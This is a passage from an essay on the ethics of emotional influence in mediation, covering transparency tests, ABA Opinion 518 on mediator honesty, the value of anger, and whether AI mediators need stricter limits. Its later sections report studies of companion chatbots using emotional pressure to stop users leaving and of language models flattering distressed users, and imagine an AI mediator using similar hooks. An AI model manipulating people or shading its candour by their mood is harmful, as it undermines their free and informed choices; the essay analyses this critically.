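Their other examples are harder to judge. One mediator serves coffee and tea after reading that warm drinks inspire warm thoughts. Another warms cookies in the room just before the session, believing that the smell makes people friendlier. Coben and Love accept both because the parties can see the food and drink, probably feel better for it, and get no special advantage if they have mediated before. They would object if the mediator secretly piped in the smell. This is a generous use of the word "transparent", since a party can see the coffee without guessing that it is meant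 to soften their view of the other side. The coffee is acceptable mainly because hardly anyone would mind if they learned why it was served.

Coben and Love consider a mediator who runs a slide show of seascapes and brooks with a hidden message, flashed every 30 seconds, urging generosity and peace. They don't object to the pictures, but they reject the message whether or not it works. Both are meant to create a gentler mood. A party who dislikes the pictures can look away or ask the mediator to turn them off, but can't object to a message they don't know about.

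Delaying lunch is harder to judge, because the parties might choose to do it. Some mediators book a whole day and put off eating because tired, hungry people compromise. Coben and Love condemn this when the mediator controls the timetable to weaken people's resolve. They think it is probably acceptable if the mediator is open about it and the parties want to use the deadline for a final push.

Coben's 2000 essay describes a Minnesota bar event at which a surprisingly large share of the mediators present approved of strongly encouraging people to skip lunch. Such tactics seem to have survived. Best (2026) writes in *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* that mediators still talk openly at conferences about stretching cases into the evening, and that those who charge by the day have little financial reason to finish in three hours. Best wants the revised standards to forbid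 using time or fatigue to press people into settling, arguing that exhausted people haven't made free and informed choices.

Silence can also be used fairly or unfairly. Most people find it uncomfortable, so a mediator may leave long gaps, hoping somebody will suggest something. Coben and Love worry most about a mediator who discovers that the more stubborn party can't bear silence and uses it to get a concession. In the jersey chat, the mediator might not reply for several minutes after the buyer refuses an offer. A company that had been through hundreds of refund mediations would wait, but a buyer in a first mediation might fill the gap with a lower demand and regret it a minute later.

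Coben and Love approve of genuine empathy because it makes people feel stronger and so better able to decide. They object to false empathy because it lacks integrity and may backfire, since people are good at detecting insincerity. But their starting example was a mediator who uses empathy to prepare a party for a request to reduce a demand substantially, and that mediator might be sincere. Someone can feel sorry for the buyer and also time the sympathy to come just before asking the buyer to accept $50. The distinction between genuine and false empathy doesn't quite resolve this case, which must be common. The distinction is also hard to apply to a language model, since nobody can easily say what would make its sympathy genuine.

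Their test suggests that the sympathy is acceptable if it helps the buyer think about whether $50 is enough, but not if it works by making refusal feel ungrateful.

Coben and Love's best example of acceptable influence comes from Margaret Shaw, a commercial mediator. During a break, a plaintiff told Shaw how hard it was to pay the mortgage. When the talks later seemed stuck, Shaw pointed out that the money on offer would pay the mortgage off, and the plaintiff saw the offer differently. They think this clarified the proposal without applying pressure. Shaw's remark was true, drew on what the plaintiff had told her, and would have worked just as well if she had explained why she was making it. Still, it probably worked through the plaintiff's relief at the thought of being free of the debt. The test protects the plaintiff's choice, but a plaintiff who is short of money may accept less than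 the claim is worth.

### Why newcomers need more openness

A technique that everyone recognises can become a kind of convention. If two experienced lawyers both know that the mediator will sound gloomy late in the afternoon, neither is misled. If only the repeat player knows, the gloom puts pressure on the other side alone, and a supposedly neutral mediator has given the repeat player an advantage. This happens even if the mediator treats both parties the same way and doesn't intend to favour either.

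Coben and Love see this risk even in reframing, which they generally accept. A mediator may describe a proposal as a gain because people reject the same proposal when it sounds like a loss. They think this can correct a bias in both parties. But they worry that experienced parties may be less affected by reframing, so they advise mediators to describe what they are doing.

Coben and Love give the same advice about proposals from the other side. People tend to undervalue an offer because an opponent made it, a bias called reactive devaluation, and some mediators avoid this by presenting the opponent's idea as their own. Coben and Love would instead ask the party, "Would you think differently about this if it had come from me?" The question makes the party aware of the bias and lets them correct it.

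Newcomers also often have little choice about taking part. Nancy Welsh, a law professor whose argument is summarised by the Resolution Systems Institute (RSI), points out that courts order some people to mediate and that others are bound by a clause in a standard contract. She argues that whoever imposes a process has a greater duty to make it fair, and that publishing more information about mediations would narrow the gap between one-time users and repeat players. If the jersey website's terms of sale sent every complaint to the same AI mediator, the seller would soon learn what made it suggest a bigger refund, while each buyer would be using it for the first time.

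### What a neutral may not say

In October 2025 the American Bar Association's ethics committee addressed one part of the problem, the truthfulness of mediators who are lawyers, in *Formal Opinion 518*. The opinion is advisory, as the American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* explains, but it is strict about bluffing.

A lawyer who negotiates for a client may bluff to some extent. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of "material fact", but by convention a client's willingness to settle and the value of a claim don't usually count as material facts. A lawyer for someone buying a jersey could therefore say "My client will never go above $50" when the client has already agreed to pay $75. A lawyer acting as mediator may not tell the seller "$50 is the most they'll pay" if the lawyer knows that's false.

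The committee's technical reason is that the exception belongs to a rule about lawyers representing clients, and a mediator has no client. A more general rule against dishonesty covers everything a lawyer does, so it still applies. The underlying reason is that the parties rely on the mediator to be neutral. People expect an opponent to exaggerate, so they discount what the opponent says. A mediator claims to be on nobody's side, which gives the parties no reason to be on guard. A false statement is therefore more likely to change a party's decision when it comes from the mediator than when it comes from the opponent.

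In a footnote to a 2006 opinion, the American Bar Association's committee said that mediators shouldn't face a stricter standard of truthfulness than advocates. It now takes the opposite view, which is closer to Cooley's. For example, it says a mediator may pass on a bluff as the other side's statement ("The seller says $50 is final"), but may not vouch for it if they know it is false, or add an "inappropriate gloss" to the other side's position.

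This would rule out much of what Coben described in 2000. A mediator who knows that a deal is close can't frighten someone into a concession by saying that the talks are collapsing. The reliance argument would also apply to an AI mediator that introduced itself as neutral, even though the rule binds only lawyers. But Opinion 518 covers only part of what Coben and Love's integrity question covers, because a mediator can exploit feelings without saying anything false. Repeatedly reminding the seller about the nephew, for example, involves no lie.

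Lawyers disagree about how much the opinion changes. Kichaven (2025), in *Mediation after ABA Opinion 518*, welcomes it as a response to a field that had gone wrong, and thinks it restricts the mediator's proposal, a settlement the mediator suggests for both sides to accept or reject. Greenspan (2026) replies that the opinion doesn't prevent such proposals and shouldn't alarm experienced mediators. Both could be right if a mediator may still suggest $65 but may not pretend to know that the seller will go no higher.

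### Whether a mediator may call a deal good

The committee also tells lawyer-mediators not to say that a settlement is in a party's best interest. A party without a lawyer might take such a statement as a lawyer's advice and assume the mediator is protecting their interests. The mediator may give truthful information that makes the answer obvious, but has to leave the conclusion to the party.

Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, thinks the opinion has helped the field by starting a discussion of tactics that confidentiality usually hides. But Waldman objects to the committee's description of the mediator's role as helping to resolve the dispute "regardless of where the interest of a party may lie." Waldman had always understood the job as helping both people reach something better for each of them than leaving the decision to a court. Waldman argues that the committee's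 account turns the mediator into a functionary who pursues closure whatever the consequences.

Waldman also doubts that the line between information and advice still means much. Under the opinion, a mediator could predict that a court would award between $250,000 and $500,000, but couldn't add that the party would therefore do well to accept $400,000. In 2000, guidance in Virginia forbade mediators even to predict how a specific legal issue would be decided. California and Florida now let mediators discuss the merits of a case. Waldman thinks that if a mediator may make the right decision obvious, the ban on advice does little more than prohibit a particular phrase.

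The criticism of the mediator's role seems stronger than the criticism of the ban. A mediator can care whether a deal is good for the parties without telling them that it is. Coben and Love make the same distinction. They want mediators to help a party see how a proposal serves that party's interests, but they object to a mediator who tries to prevent regrets by privately congratulating both sides on a good deal while believing that only one side got one. They add that a mediator never knows for sure why someone settles or whether the deal is good for that person. They would have the mediator praise the parties' hard work and ask whether the terms meet the needs the parties described.

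The phrase "This is in your best interest" also affects feelings, which Waldman's argument doesn't address. It relieves a worried person of the decision, whereas even a very clear forecast leaves them to weigh the risk, the cost and how much an apology matters.

### Vague words and weak enforcement

The obvious complaint about Coben and Love's test is that "tricky" and "integrity" mean different things to different people. They often hedge their own verdicts with words such as "arguably" and "probably", and they say only that a move that passes both questions is "more likely" to be sound. They also accept that a mediator who cares only about settlement will use different moves from one who wants the parties to understand each other. Their test therefore doesn't meet Cooley's demand for clear rules that everyone can obey.

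Clear rules have been tried, but they cover only the cruder offences. Coben reports that Florida's court rules forbade mediators to misrepresent material facts, while Minnesota's forbade them to make false statements of fact or law, material or not. Neither rule prevents a mediator from using a well-timed silence or a box of tissues to influence a party's emotions. Coben thought most manipulation was too subtle for legislation and expected the public to keep relying on mediators' self-restraint, which he called a fragile safety net. A firm ban on lying, with a looser test for everything else, is probably the best available approach.

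The looser test becomes more definite if someone asks the parties. A buyer who learns afterwards why the mediator went silent can say whether they feel tricked. An AI mediator that works in text makes this easier to check because it leaves a complete record of what it wrote to each side.

Enforcement is a separate weakness. Imperati and Maser (*Why Does Anyone Mediate if Mediation Risks Psychological Dissatisfaction*, 2014) point out that Oregon law protected mediators from liability for mere negligence, and that the state mediation association's complaints process was voluntary and non-binding. They want standards to be mandatory, and mediators who charge fees to be liable for malpractice like other professionals.

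### How much a mediator can disclose

Wayne Brazil, a mediator and former federal magistrate judge, would like to be transparent but explains in *The Mediator as Medium* (2017) why he can't be entirely. People tell mediators things in confidence. Explaining the motive for every remark takes time, and parties may mistake the explanation for bias. A mediator who talks freely about the mood in the other room may make both sides more guarded, because each side wonders what the mediator is saying about it. Some negotiators suspect that an open manner is a trick for getting inside their heads.

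Brazil adds that many clients want a mediator to soften harsh messages and not pass on some emotions at all. He believes that even people unfamiliar with closed, tactical mediation often expect this. If he is right, softening is less of a secret than Coben suggests, though neither offers data on what newcomers expect.

Imperati and Maser show that even a candid mediator would struggle to disclose everything. In their example, two parties and a mediator vote on how to proceed. An evaluative mediator gives opinions on the case, a facilitative one helps the parties talk, and a transformative one focuses on how they treat each other.

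| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Evaluative | Facilitative | Transformative |
| Party 2 | Facilitative | Transformative | Evaluative |
| Mediator | Transformative | Evaluative | Facilitative |

Evaluative beats facilitative by two votes to one, facilitative beats transformative, and transformative beats evaluative, so no option beats both of the others. If the mediator first asks the group to choose between evaluative and facilitative, and then between the winner and transformative, the group ends up with transformative, the mediator's favourite. Party 1 could get the evaluative style by having the group start with the other two. Mediators don't normally have a vote, but they often decide what people discuss first.

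Imperati and Maser connect this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They ask whether mediators should explain the proof to the parties beforehand, and admit that this would make everyone unsure about taking part.

They propose that the mediator and parties discuss, before the mediation starts, whether the mediator will offer opinions, raise points nobody else has raised, or use confidential information to bring the sides together. The discussion would also cover which persuasive techniques the mediator will use and when. This addresses several of Brazil's difficulties, because a mediator can describe a method without revealing a confidence, for example by saying, "I sometimes soften messages, and you can ask me to pass yours on word for word."

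In *Transparent Mediation*, Gross (2011) gives a sample opening statement in which the mediator explains active listening and promises to point out some other methods as they come up. Gross also describes Michael Moffitt's distinction between telling people what the mediator is doing and telling them why. Explaining why often reveals how the mediator hopes to influence the parties' feelings. A mediator who says "Let's take ten minutes" discloses the pause, but adding "because I think you'd both write something calmer" also discloses the emotional aim and lets a party reply that they don't want to be calmer.

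Best would reduce the need for such explanations by making joint sessions the norm again. Best writes that in many mediations the parties never speak to each other, and a mediator filters everything that passes between them. When both sides hear every word, neither has to wonder what the mediator told the other in private. But Best accepts private sessions where safety, unequal power or the parties' emotional state requires them, and an exchange like the jersey dispute might well require one.

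An AI mediator could explain its methods at whatever length a party wanted without using up expensive mediation time. It would still have to keep confidences, and its operator couldn't disclose a habit the AI had learned in training if nobody had noticed it.

Many mediators fear that a technique stops working once they explain it. Coben and Love think this is a mistake, but Gross knew of no study that had tested the effectiveness of openly explaining techniques during a mediation. If Coben and Love are right, mediators lose little by being open, but openness also protects the parties less than it seems to, since someone can know exactly what the mediator is doing and still be moved by it. The protection then has to come from being able to refuse, so the mediator would need to explain the technique before using it and stop if the party said no.

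## The case for letting the parties express anger rather than reducing it

Some mediators would object to calming the jersey buyer even if the mediator said openly, "I'd like to help you calm down", and stopped when asked. They think the other side can learn things it needs to know from a party's anger, such as what the party values and how they believe they were wronged. On this view, the mediator should help people say these things and be understood. In *Transformative Mediation*, Bush and Folger (2010) trace the schools of mediation to different beliefs about what help people in conflict want. Mediators who calm people down mostly assume that people want an agreement. Bush and Folger think people most want to escape the way the conflict is making them treat each other.

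### What a transformative mediator does with anger

Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out transformative mediation in a 1994 book. In *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*, Bush and Pope (2002) explain it through an invented family. Siblings Susan and Jim Ellis are fighting over the family business while their father is dying. Jim tells Susan that their father never thought her capable of a major role. She is outraged, but she also begins to doubt her abilities and dislikes herself for seeing a brother she admired as power-hungry. Jim feels much the same about her.

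Bush and Pope believe that conflict makes people weak, meaning confused and out of control, and self-absorbed, meaning suspicious and closed to the other person's view. They believe people find this harder to bear than the loss of money or a legal right. The mediator tries to support an "empowerment" shift, in which a party becomes clearer, more confident and better able to decide, and a "recognition" shift, in which a party becomes more open to the other side's view. In *Transformative Mediation*, Bush (2014) describes taking both ideas from watching parties, who were as struck by these shifts as the observers were.

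When a party is angry, the mediator mainly uses reflection, repeating what the party said in nearly the same words, however harsh. If the jersey buyer writes that the seller is a liar and a crook, the mediator might answer, "You're saying the seller lied to you, and you think they're a crook." The mediator doesn't remove the "sting" or turn the anger into a request for a refund. Bush and Pope reason that people who hear their own words can explain them, add to them or take back an exaggeration. The seller, meanwhile, can listen without having to answer at once.

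Bush and Pope reject several moves that other mediators consider helpful, because each replaces the parties' judgment with the mediator's. They argue that a mediator shouldn't interrupt an argument about the past by turning to the future, stress what the parties have in common, or tell a frightened person that everyone feels that way. Shifting attention from past to future was one of the 13 moves that Tan and colleagues gave their language model to choose from. A developer who builds an AI mediator around such a list sides against Bush and Pope, perhaps without knowing about the disagreement.

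Minissale (2026), in *Managing feelings, making deals*, observed and interviewed commercial mediators in Italy and found that they instil hope to keep the parties engaged and doubt to make them less certain of their case. A transformative mediator, by contrast, would let the parties become hopeful or doubtful on their own.

Transformative mediators still hope the parties will feel a certain way. Bush and Pope count becoming calmer as a sign of empowerment, and Susan reports that she grew calmer as the mediator repeated her words back to her. Bush and Pope also concede that a silence, or a glance at the other party, can push someone to speak before they're ready. If the buyer stays angry, however, a transformative mediator has to accept that as the buyer's choice, whereas a mediator who is trying to calm the buyer has failed.

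The best-known trial of the method took place at the United States Postal Service, which adopted it as the only model for its workplace mediation programme. Bush and Pope cite studies of the programme that found people treating each other better. Gaynier doubts those studies. One, which Folger co-wrote, relied on reports from observers instead of the disputants. Gaynier also judged 13 of the 28 questions and answer options in one section of a separate survey of the programme's mediators to be slanted towards the transformative approach. For example, the survey offered "empowerment/recognition" as one of three labels for the statement "The Mediator asked us what we thought should be done". The programme shows that a large employer can run mediation this way, but it's much weaker evidence that letting anger stand works better than softening it.

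### Asking what the anger is about

Cheryl Picard and Janet Siltanen (2013) treat emotions such as anger as a way to find the values that a party feels are under threat. In insight mediation, the approach they discuss, the mediator follows up a strong feeling by asking what matters to the person and what they fear will happen to it. A mediator might ask the jersey buyer, "What was the worst part of opening the parcel?" If the buyer answers that they had promised the nephew this jersey, the argument is about a broken promise to a dying child as well as $75. If the buyer answers that the seller's review called them a fraud, the review may matter more than either party had realised.

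A mediator who first calms the buyer might never ask these questions. But Bush and Pope would also object to asking them, because they regard probing for the "real, underlying issues" as leading the party. Their objection has some force when the mediator is a language model, which can produce a plausible theory about almost anyone. If the buyer is simply annoyed at being cheated, but the model infers grief and asks a series of questions about it, the buyer has to argue with the mediator as well as the seller.

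### Anger that fits the facts

The arguments so far have defended anger as useful to the mediation. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) makes a case for anger that doesn't depend on its being useful to anyone. She starts from a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where the novelist James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to Black Americans. William F. Buckley, a conservative editor, accepted that the situation was "dastardly" but warned that bitterness would only hurt Black people themselves. Srinivasan calls this kind of argument the counterproductivity critique. She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be the right response.

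Her answer is that anger can be apt, or fitting, whatever its effects. For anger to be apt, there has to have been a real moral wrong, and the angry person has to know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Anger differs from disappointment in that someone angry about a betrayal holds that it shouldn't have happened, rather than just wishing it hadn't.

Srinivasan points out that people readily accept this in private life. Suppose an unfaithful lover says, "You shouldn't get angry, because it will just make me cheat more." The prediction may be correct, but by making it the lover changes the subject from what they did to what the anger will achieve, which gives the other person a second reason to be angry.

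Srinivasan thinks apt anger has value even when it only makes things worse, and she compares it to the appreciation of beauty. A person who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly but felt nothing would be missing something, much like a person who knew that a painting was beautiful but was never moved by it. Expressing anger is also a way to call on other people to see the wrong. Victims who suppress their anger to improve their position may be choosing wisely, but they give something up. Srinivasan thinks that having to make this choice is a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice. She doesn't conclude that victims should always stay angry, but she argues that anyone who tells them to stop has to explain why the victims' practical interests should come first.

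A mediator who tells the jersey buyer "Getting angry won't get your $75 back" is in roughly Buckley's position. The advice may be sound, but it treats an alleged lie as a practical problem for the buyer. Emotion scoring carries a related risk. Srinivasan observes that bigots dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, which attributes her anger to her character and avoids the question of whether it is justified. An anger score of 0.8 isn't an insult, but it also measures only the feeling and does not show whether the seller changed the website.

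The mediator usually can't answer that question. If the seller's account is true, then on Srinivasan's view the buyer's anger is excusable but not apt, because the wrong never took place. The jersey buyer and seller may both be sincerely but mistakenly furious. A neutral person can't use her argument to decide whose anger to support, but it does count against treating anger as only an obstacle while the facts are in dispute. Her main examples concern racism and other systematic oppression, and the duty to bear witness to a wrong is presumably weaker when the wrong involves a $75 jersey.

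Srinivasan rejects the view that people may feel as angry as they like provided they don't act angry. Using an AI mediator to rewrite messages relies on a similar view, since it leaves the buyer's feelings alone and changes only what the seller reads. But if one purpose of anger is to make someone else see the wrong, rewriting the messages defeats that purpose.

### Who pays for a rule of calm

In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo, a law professor who also mediated, argued that pressure to be calm can harm the weaker party. She was writing about divorcing parents whom courts required to mediate, often without their lawyers in the room. She thought many mediators were unable or unwilling to deal with women's anger, even when it was reasonable. A wife may have given way to her husband for years before becoming angry enough to object. If the mediator treats her anger as out of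 place, she learns from a supposedly neutral person that objecting is the problem. The husband is also expected to stay calm, but this harms him less if the old arrangement suited him.

Bush and Pope recall that critics attacked Grillo severely for using composite cases. Bush and Pope defend her and use a composite case themselves. Grillo's article identifies a danger convincingly, but it can't show how often it occurs in mediation.

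The anthropologist Laura Nader made a broader version of the argument. She used the term "harmony ideology" for the belief that conflict is bad in itself and that reasonable people reach agreement. In her account, the movement for alternatives to court that arose in the United States in the 1970s replaced concern for justice with concern for harmony, and treated people with legal complaints as people who needed to communicate better. But harmony doesn't always serve the powerful. The Zapotec villagers Nader had studied in Mexico presented themselves as harmonious partly to keep the state out of their affairs.

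Suppose an online seller edits its listings after people have paid, and a hundred buyers complain through an AI mediator. If the mediator rewrites each accusation as a regrettable misunderstanding, the seller reads a hundred mild messages and pays some refunds. Each buyer has had a calm, private conversation, but none has made the seller answer the accusation.

Power also affects whose anger a mediator notices. Subordinates in workplace conflicts tend to hide even strong emotions, while supervisors tend to express even slight ones, according to *A Matter of Feelings* (Kalter, 2021). Human mediators may misread the parties as a result. An AI system that judges emotion from wording could make the same mistake and conclude that a polite employee has no strong feelings about being dismissed.

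### What a softened message leaves out

Suppose the jersey buyer writes, "You're a liar. You took Kobe's name off that page after I paid, my nephew is dying, and I want my $75 and an apology." The table shows two ways an AI mediator could relay this to the seller. All the wording is invented.

| The buyer's words | Softened version | Version that keeps the anger |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a liar." | "The buyer is disappointed" | "The buyer is furious and believes you lied." |
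| "You took Kobe's name off that page after I paid" | "and feels the listing was unclear." | "The buyer says you removed Bryant's name after taking the money." |
| "my nephew is dying" | (left out) | "The jersey was for a nephew who is dying." |
| "I want my $75 and an apology." | "They would like a refund and an apology." | "They want the full $75 and an apology." |

The softened version keeps both demands, so a busy reader might not notice what it changes. "A refund" could mean $50, the amount one seller in the recorded chats offered. The buyer accused the seller of a deliberate act, but the softened version mentions an unclear listing, which a seller can regret without admitting anything. "Disappointed" changes the kind of complaint as well as its strength, because on Srinivasan's distinction a disappointed buyer isn't saying that the seller did wrong. The seller may then send the money,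 see no reason to apologise, and be baffled when the buyer refuses the deal.

In Slaw's June 2026 column *AI in Mediation. the Tool Is Not the Process*, a mediator advises colleagues who use AI for reframing to check that the result preserves the speaker's intended meaning, "level of emotion" and substantive concern. The softened version doesn't meet this standard. The column also warns against language that softens or strengthens a party's position without careful human review. It still lists help with inflammatory language among AI's useful applications, and rates reframing as a moderate risk, lower than live transcription or drafting a settlement.

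The version in the right-hand column of the table comes close to meeting this standard. It names the anger, keeps the accusation and attributes both to the buyer, so the mediator doesn't endorse them. The seller no longer hears the buyer call them a liar directly, but that loss probably does them little harm. Bush and Pope would keep the harsher words, but their mediator repeats them to the buyer, who can then correct the wording. The buyer can't do this if an AI mediator rewrites the message and sends it straight to the seller. No human checks the rewrite either, unless the operator provides a reviewer, and waiting for one would slow down a live chat.

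### What venting does

Leaving the anger in a message can provoke the other party. In the recorded jersey disputes, an accusation of lying often brought a threat in return. Many mediators nevertheless believe that people need to let anger out before they can negotiate. Duffy (2010) calls pent-up emotion a possible roadblock to negotiation and quotes Barsky, who expects people "freed from the burden of unexpressed emotions" to be more likely to work on the problem.

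Laboratory evidence is against letting the parties vent their anger. In a 2002 experiment, the psychologist Brad Bushman angered 600 students by giving them insulting comments on an essay, supposedly from another participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. Those who hit the bag while thinking about the person felt angriest and behaved most aggressively afterwards, and those who sat quietly were the least aggressive. In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman reviewed 154 studies and found that activities that lower physical arousal, such as meditation and slow breathing, reduced anger, while those that raise it, such as jogging, generally did not. These findings favour a ten-minute pause over venting.

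Mediators have reached similar conclusions from experience. A mediator writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Mediation as a Megaphone* learned "the hard way" about emotional flooding, in which feelings overwhelm people until they can't think. It happened when mediators encouraged parties to talk through their issues together and didn't expect such strong feelings. Plaintiff Magazine's *Emotions in mediation* accepts that people need to express emotion, but recommends doing it a little at a time, through statements such as "I felt angry when I was fired." The buyer could say "I felt angry when I saw the wrong name on the jersey", which expresses the anger without accusing the seller.

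Hitting a punching bag is a poor model of mediation because the bag can't respond to the anger or understand it. The closest field evidence is the eBay study by Friedman and colleagues, where angry complaints reached the other side unfiltered and settlement became less likely. *Getting to the Heart of Conflict* suggests that anger may have a different effect when somebody acknowledges it. The research is evidence against expressing anger simply to get rid of it, and against angry parties writing to each other without a mediator. It provides much less evidence about a mediator who receives the anger and makes sure the other side understands it. Testing that would mean randomly assigning similar disputes to a mediator who reflects anger or one who softens it.

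Some arguments for letting the parties express anger are therefore damaged more than others. Barsky's depends on venting working. Bush and Pope instead tell mediators not to dismiss angry statements as "merely 'venting'", because they see the speaker as trying to regain control or be understood. Srinivasan had already accepted that anger may backfire.

Some angry people want help to calm down. Baldwin said in a 1961 interview that for a Black American the first problem was how to control rage "so that it won't destroy you". Srinivasan quotes him and thinks telling victims to hold on to their anger can show as little care for them as telling them to let it go. A jersey buyer who asks for a break should get one. A mediator who refused because anger carries moral information would be using the buyer to make a point.

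Anger can also frighten the other party into giving in. That may be healthy pressure on the badly rated eBay traders whom Friedman and colleagues studied. Between a supervisor and an employee, or a violent husband and his wife, it would let the more frightening party win. Bush and Pope's mediator would do little to prevent this, because they count even the urge to avoid unfairness among the directive impulses a mediator should resist. If one person refuses to continue a discussion, Bush and Pope would have the mediator discuss the refusal next, but a frightened person may not dare to refuse.

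A mediator can protect the employee by hearing the supervisor's anger in a private caucus and telling the employee only what the supervisor is angry about. This softened message loses some of what the anger would have conveyed, so the mediator should at least ask the employee how much of the original they want to hear.

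## The case for stricter limits on machines than on human mediators

The positions so far apply the same rule to human and AI mediators, but other people think machines need a stricter one. They might let Margaret Shaw remind a plaintiff that the settlement would pay off the mortgage, but forbid an AI mediator to use what it learned about the mortgage in a private chat, or require it to ask first. Their reasons are that a machine's sympathy is simulated, that a company and a training process set its aims, that it can track each party's reactions and adapt, that one design is used in a huge number of disputes, and that people can't read its motives. Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong, and they support different limits.

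### Sympathy without feeling

An AI mediator can write "I'm so sorry about your nephew" without feeling any sorrow. Almost all the interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described chatbots' empathy as a programmed imitation. One thought you can see whether a person is feigning empathy, but with a chatbot "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it.

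Human mediators also feign sympathy. A mediator handling the fifth divorce of the week may feel nothing while saying "that must have been hard", and Coben and Love object to false empathy in people too. The main difference is that a machine can never be sincere, which supports a fairly narrow limit on its wording. An AI mediator could do without claims about its own feelings, such as "I'm heartbroken for you", and still write "You were looking forward to giving your nephew this present", which is about the buyer and can be true whoever writes it.

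*Computer says "No"* (2022) raises the more serious objection that even a chatbot that identified emotions perfectly would lack a sound value system for deciding which emotions to validate and which to soothe. In mediation, people disagree about exactly that choice. But a developer can write a policy for it, and many human mediators have never examined their own values. The objection applies best to a model that makes the choice by default, without such a policy.

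Telling people that sympathy is simulated would be enough protection if the sympathy then stopped working. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing people AI-written replies to their emotional situations and labelling each reply as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the human had used AI, so human mediators who let software draft their messages risk seeming less empathic if the parties suspect it.

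The penalty for labelling advice as AI-written isn't large or consistent, though. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered the empathy ratings of the same advice by about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found little penalty in two experiments, with 641 and 500 people, on advice for someone facing a break-up. In the first, AI-written advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and human advice 3.58, and the label made no significant difference. But the raters were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to mind whether its author felt any concern.

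Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between truthfully labeled human and AI replies. In three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then chose a reply from a "human" or an "AI" deck. They chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. Yet when they chose the AI deck, they rated its replies higher than the human ones.

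So knowing that a mediator is a machine somewhat weakens the effect of its sympathy, but much of the effect remains. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about companion chatbots in *Feeling Machines*, because people form deep attachments to them while fully aware that they are machines. All of these experiments measured how a reply felt, not whether a comforted person then accepted less money.

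### What the operator gains

A company that runs an AI mediator may earn more when cases settle, or when the large sellers that send it disputes are happy with the results. Similarly, most companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn more if people keep chatting.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for example by expressing hurt or hinting at something interesting to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used no emotional pressure in its 200 replies.

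The researchers then tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave one of six replies, and people could leave or keep chatting.

| The bot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
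| A description of grabbing the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for that person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity partly explained why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five pressure conditions. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In later experiments, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, and people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others.

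The equivalent of the goodbye in mediation is a message like the jersey buyer's "I'm done with this". An AI mediator might reply, "Before you go, the seller has told me something you'd want to know." That reply would use the most effective tactic in the table, and it would interfere with the party's freedom to walk out, on which self-determination depends. Greg Bond habitually sits between the clients and the door for the same purpose, but the clients can see where he is sitting.

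The comparison is limited because people in the experiment stayed for a minute or two and gave up nothing of value. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. The jersey buyer might also gain by staying, if the seller really has improved the offer. The experiment shows that a well-timed sentence can delay someone's exit, but provides no evidence that it can win a concession.

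The result for Flourish also counts against treating all machines alike. Flourish is only one app and differed from the others in several ways, but its result suggests that an operator's aims matter more than the technology. A flat fee, such as Adri's $299 per case, gives the operator less reason to push for settlement than a fee for each deal would. Human mediators are also tempted to push, which is why the Model Standards include a warning about settlement rates. But each human mediator has to choose to push in each case, while a company can make its system push in every case by changing one setting.

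### Telling each side what it wants to hear

An operator with good intentions may still deploy a model with bad tendencies, such as flattering people or agreeing with them too readily (sycophancy). In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy using 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Seven language models first judged the behaviour of an unnamed narrator, then received the same post as a message from the user.

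When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it often dropped the criticism in its reply to the user. The rate ranged from 27.7% to 46.3% across models. Adding a note that the user had recently felt lonely raised the rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about recent distress raised it by 10.3. On another 400 posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, notes about negative moods mostly led the models to avoid taking a position instead of agreeing outright.

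A mediator isn't supposed to tell the buyer who was in the wrong, so avoiding a verdict can be good practice, but the models' candour depended on the user's mood. Suppose each party asks in a caucus how strong their case is. The seller, who writes calmly, learns that the website's wording was ambiguous and might count against them. The buyer, who has mentioned the dying nephew, gets sympathy and vague remarks about how complicated these situations are. The mediator's kindness leaves the buyer knowing less than the seller when they return to bargaining.

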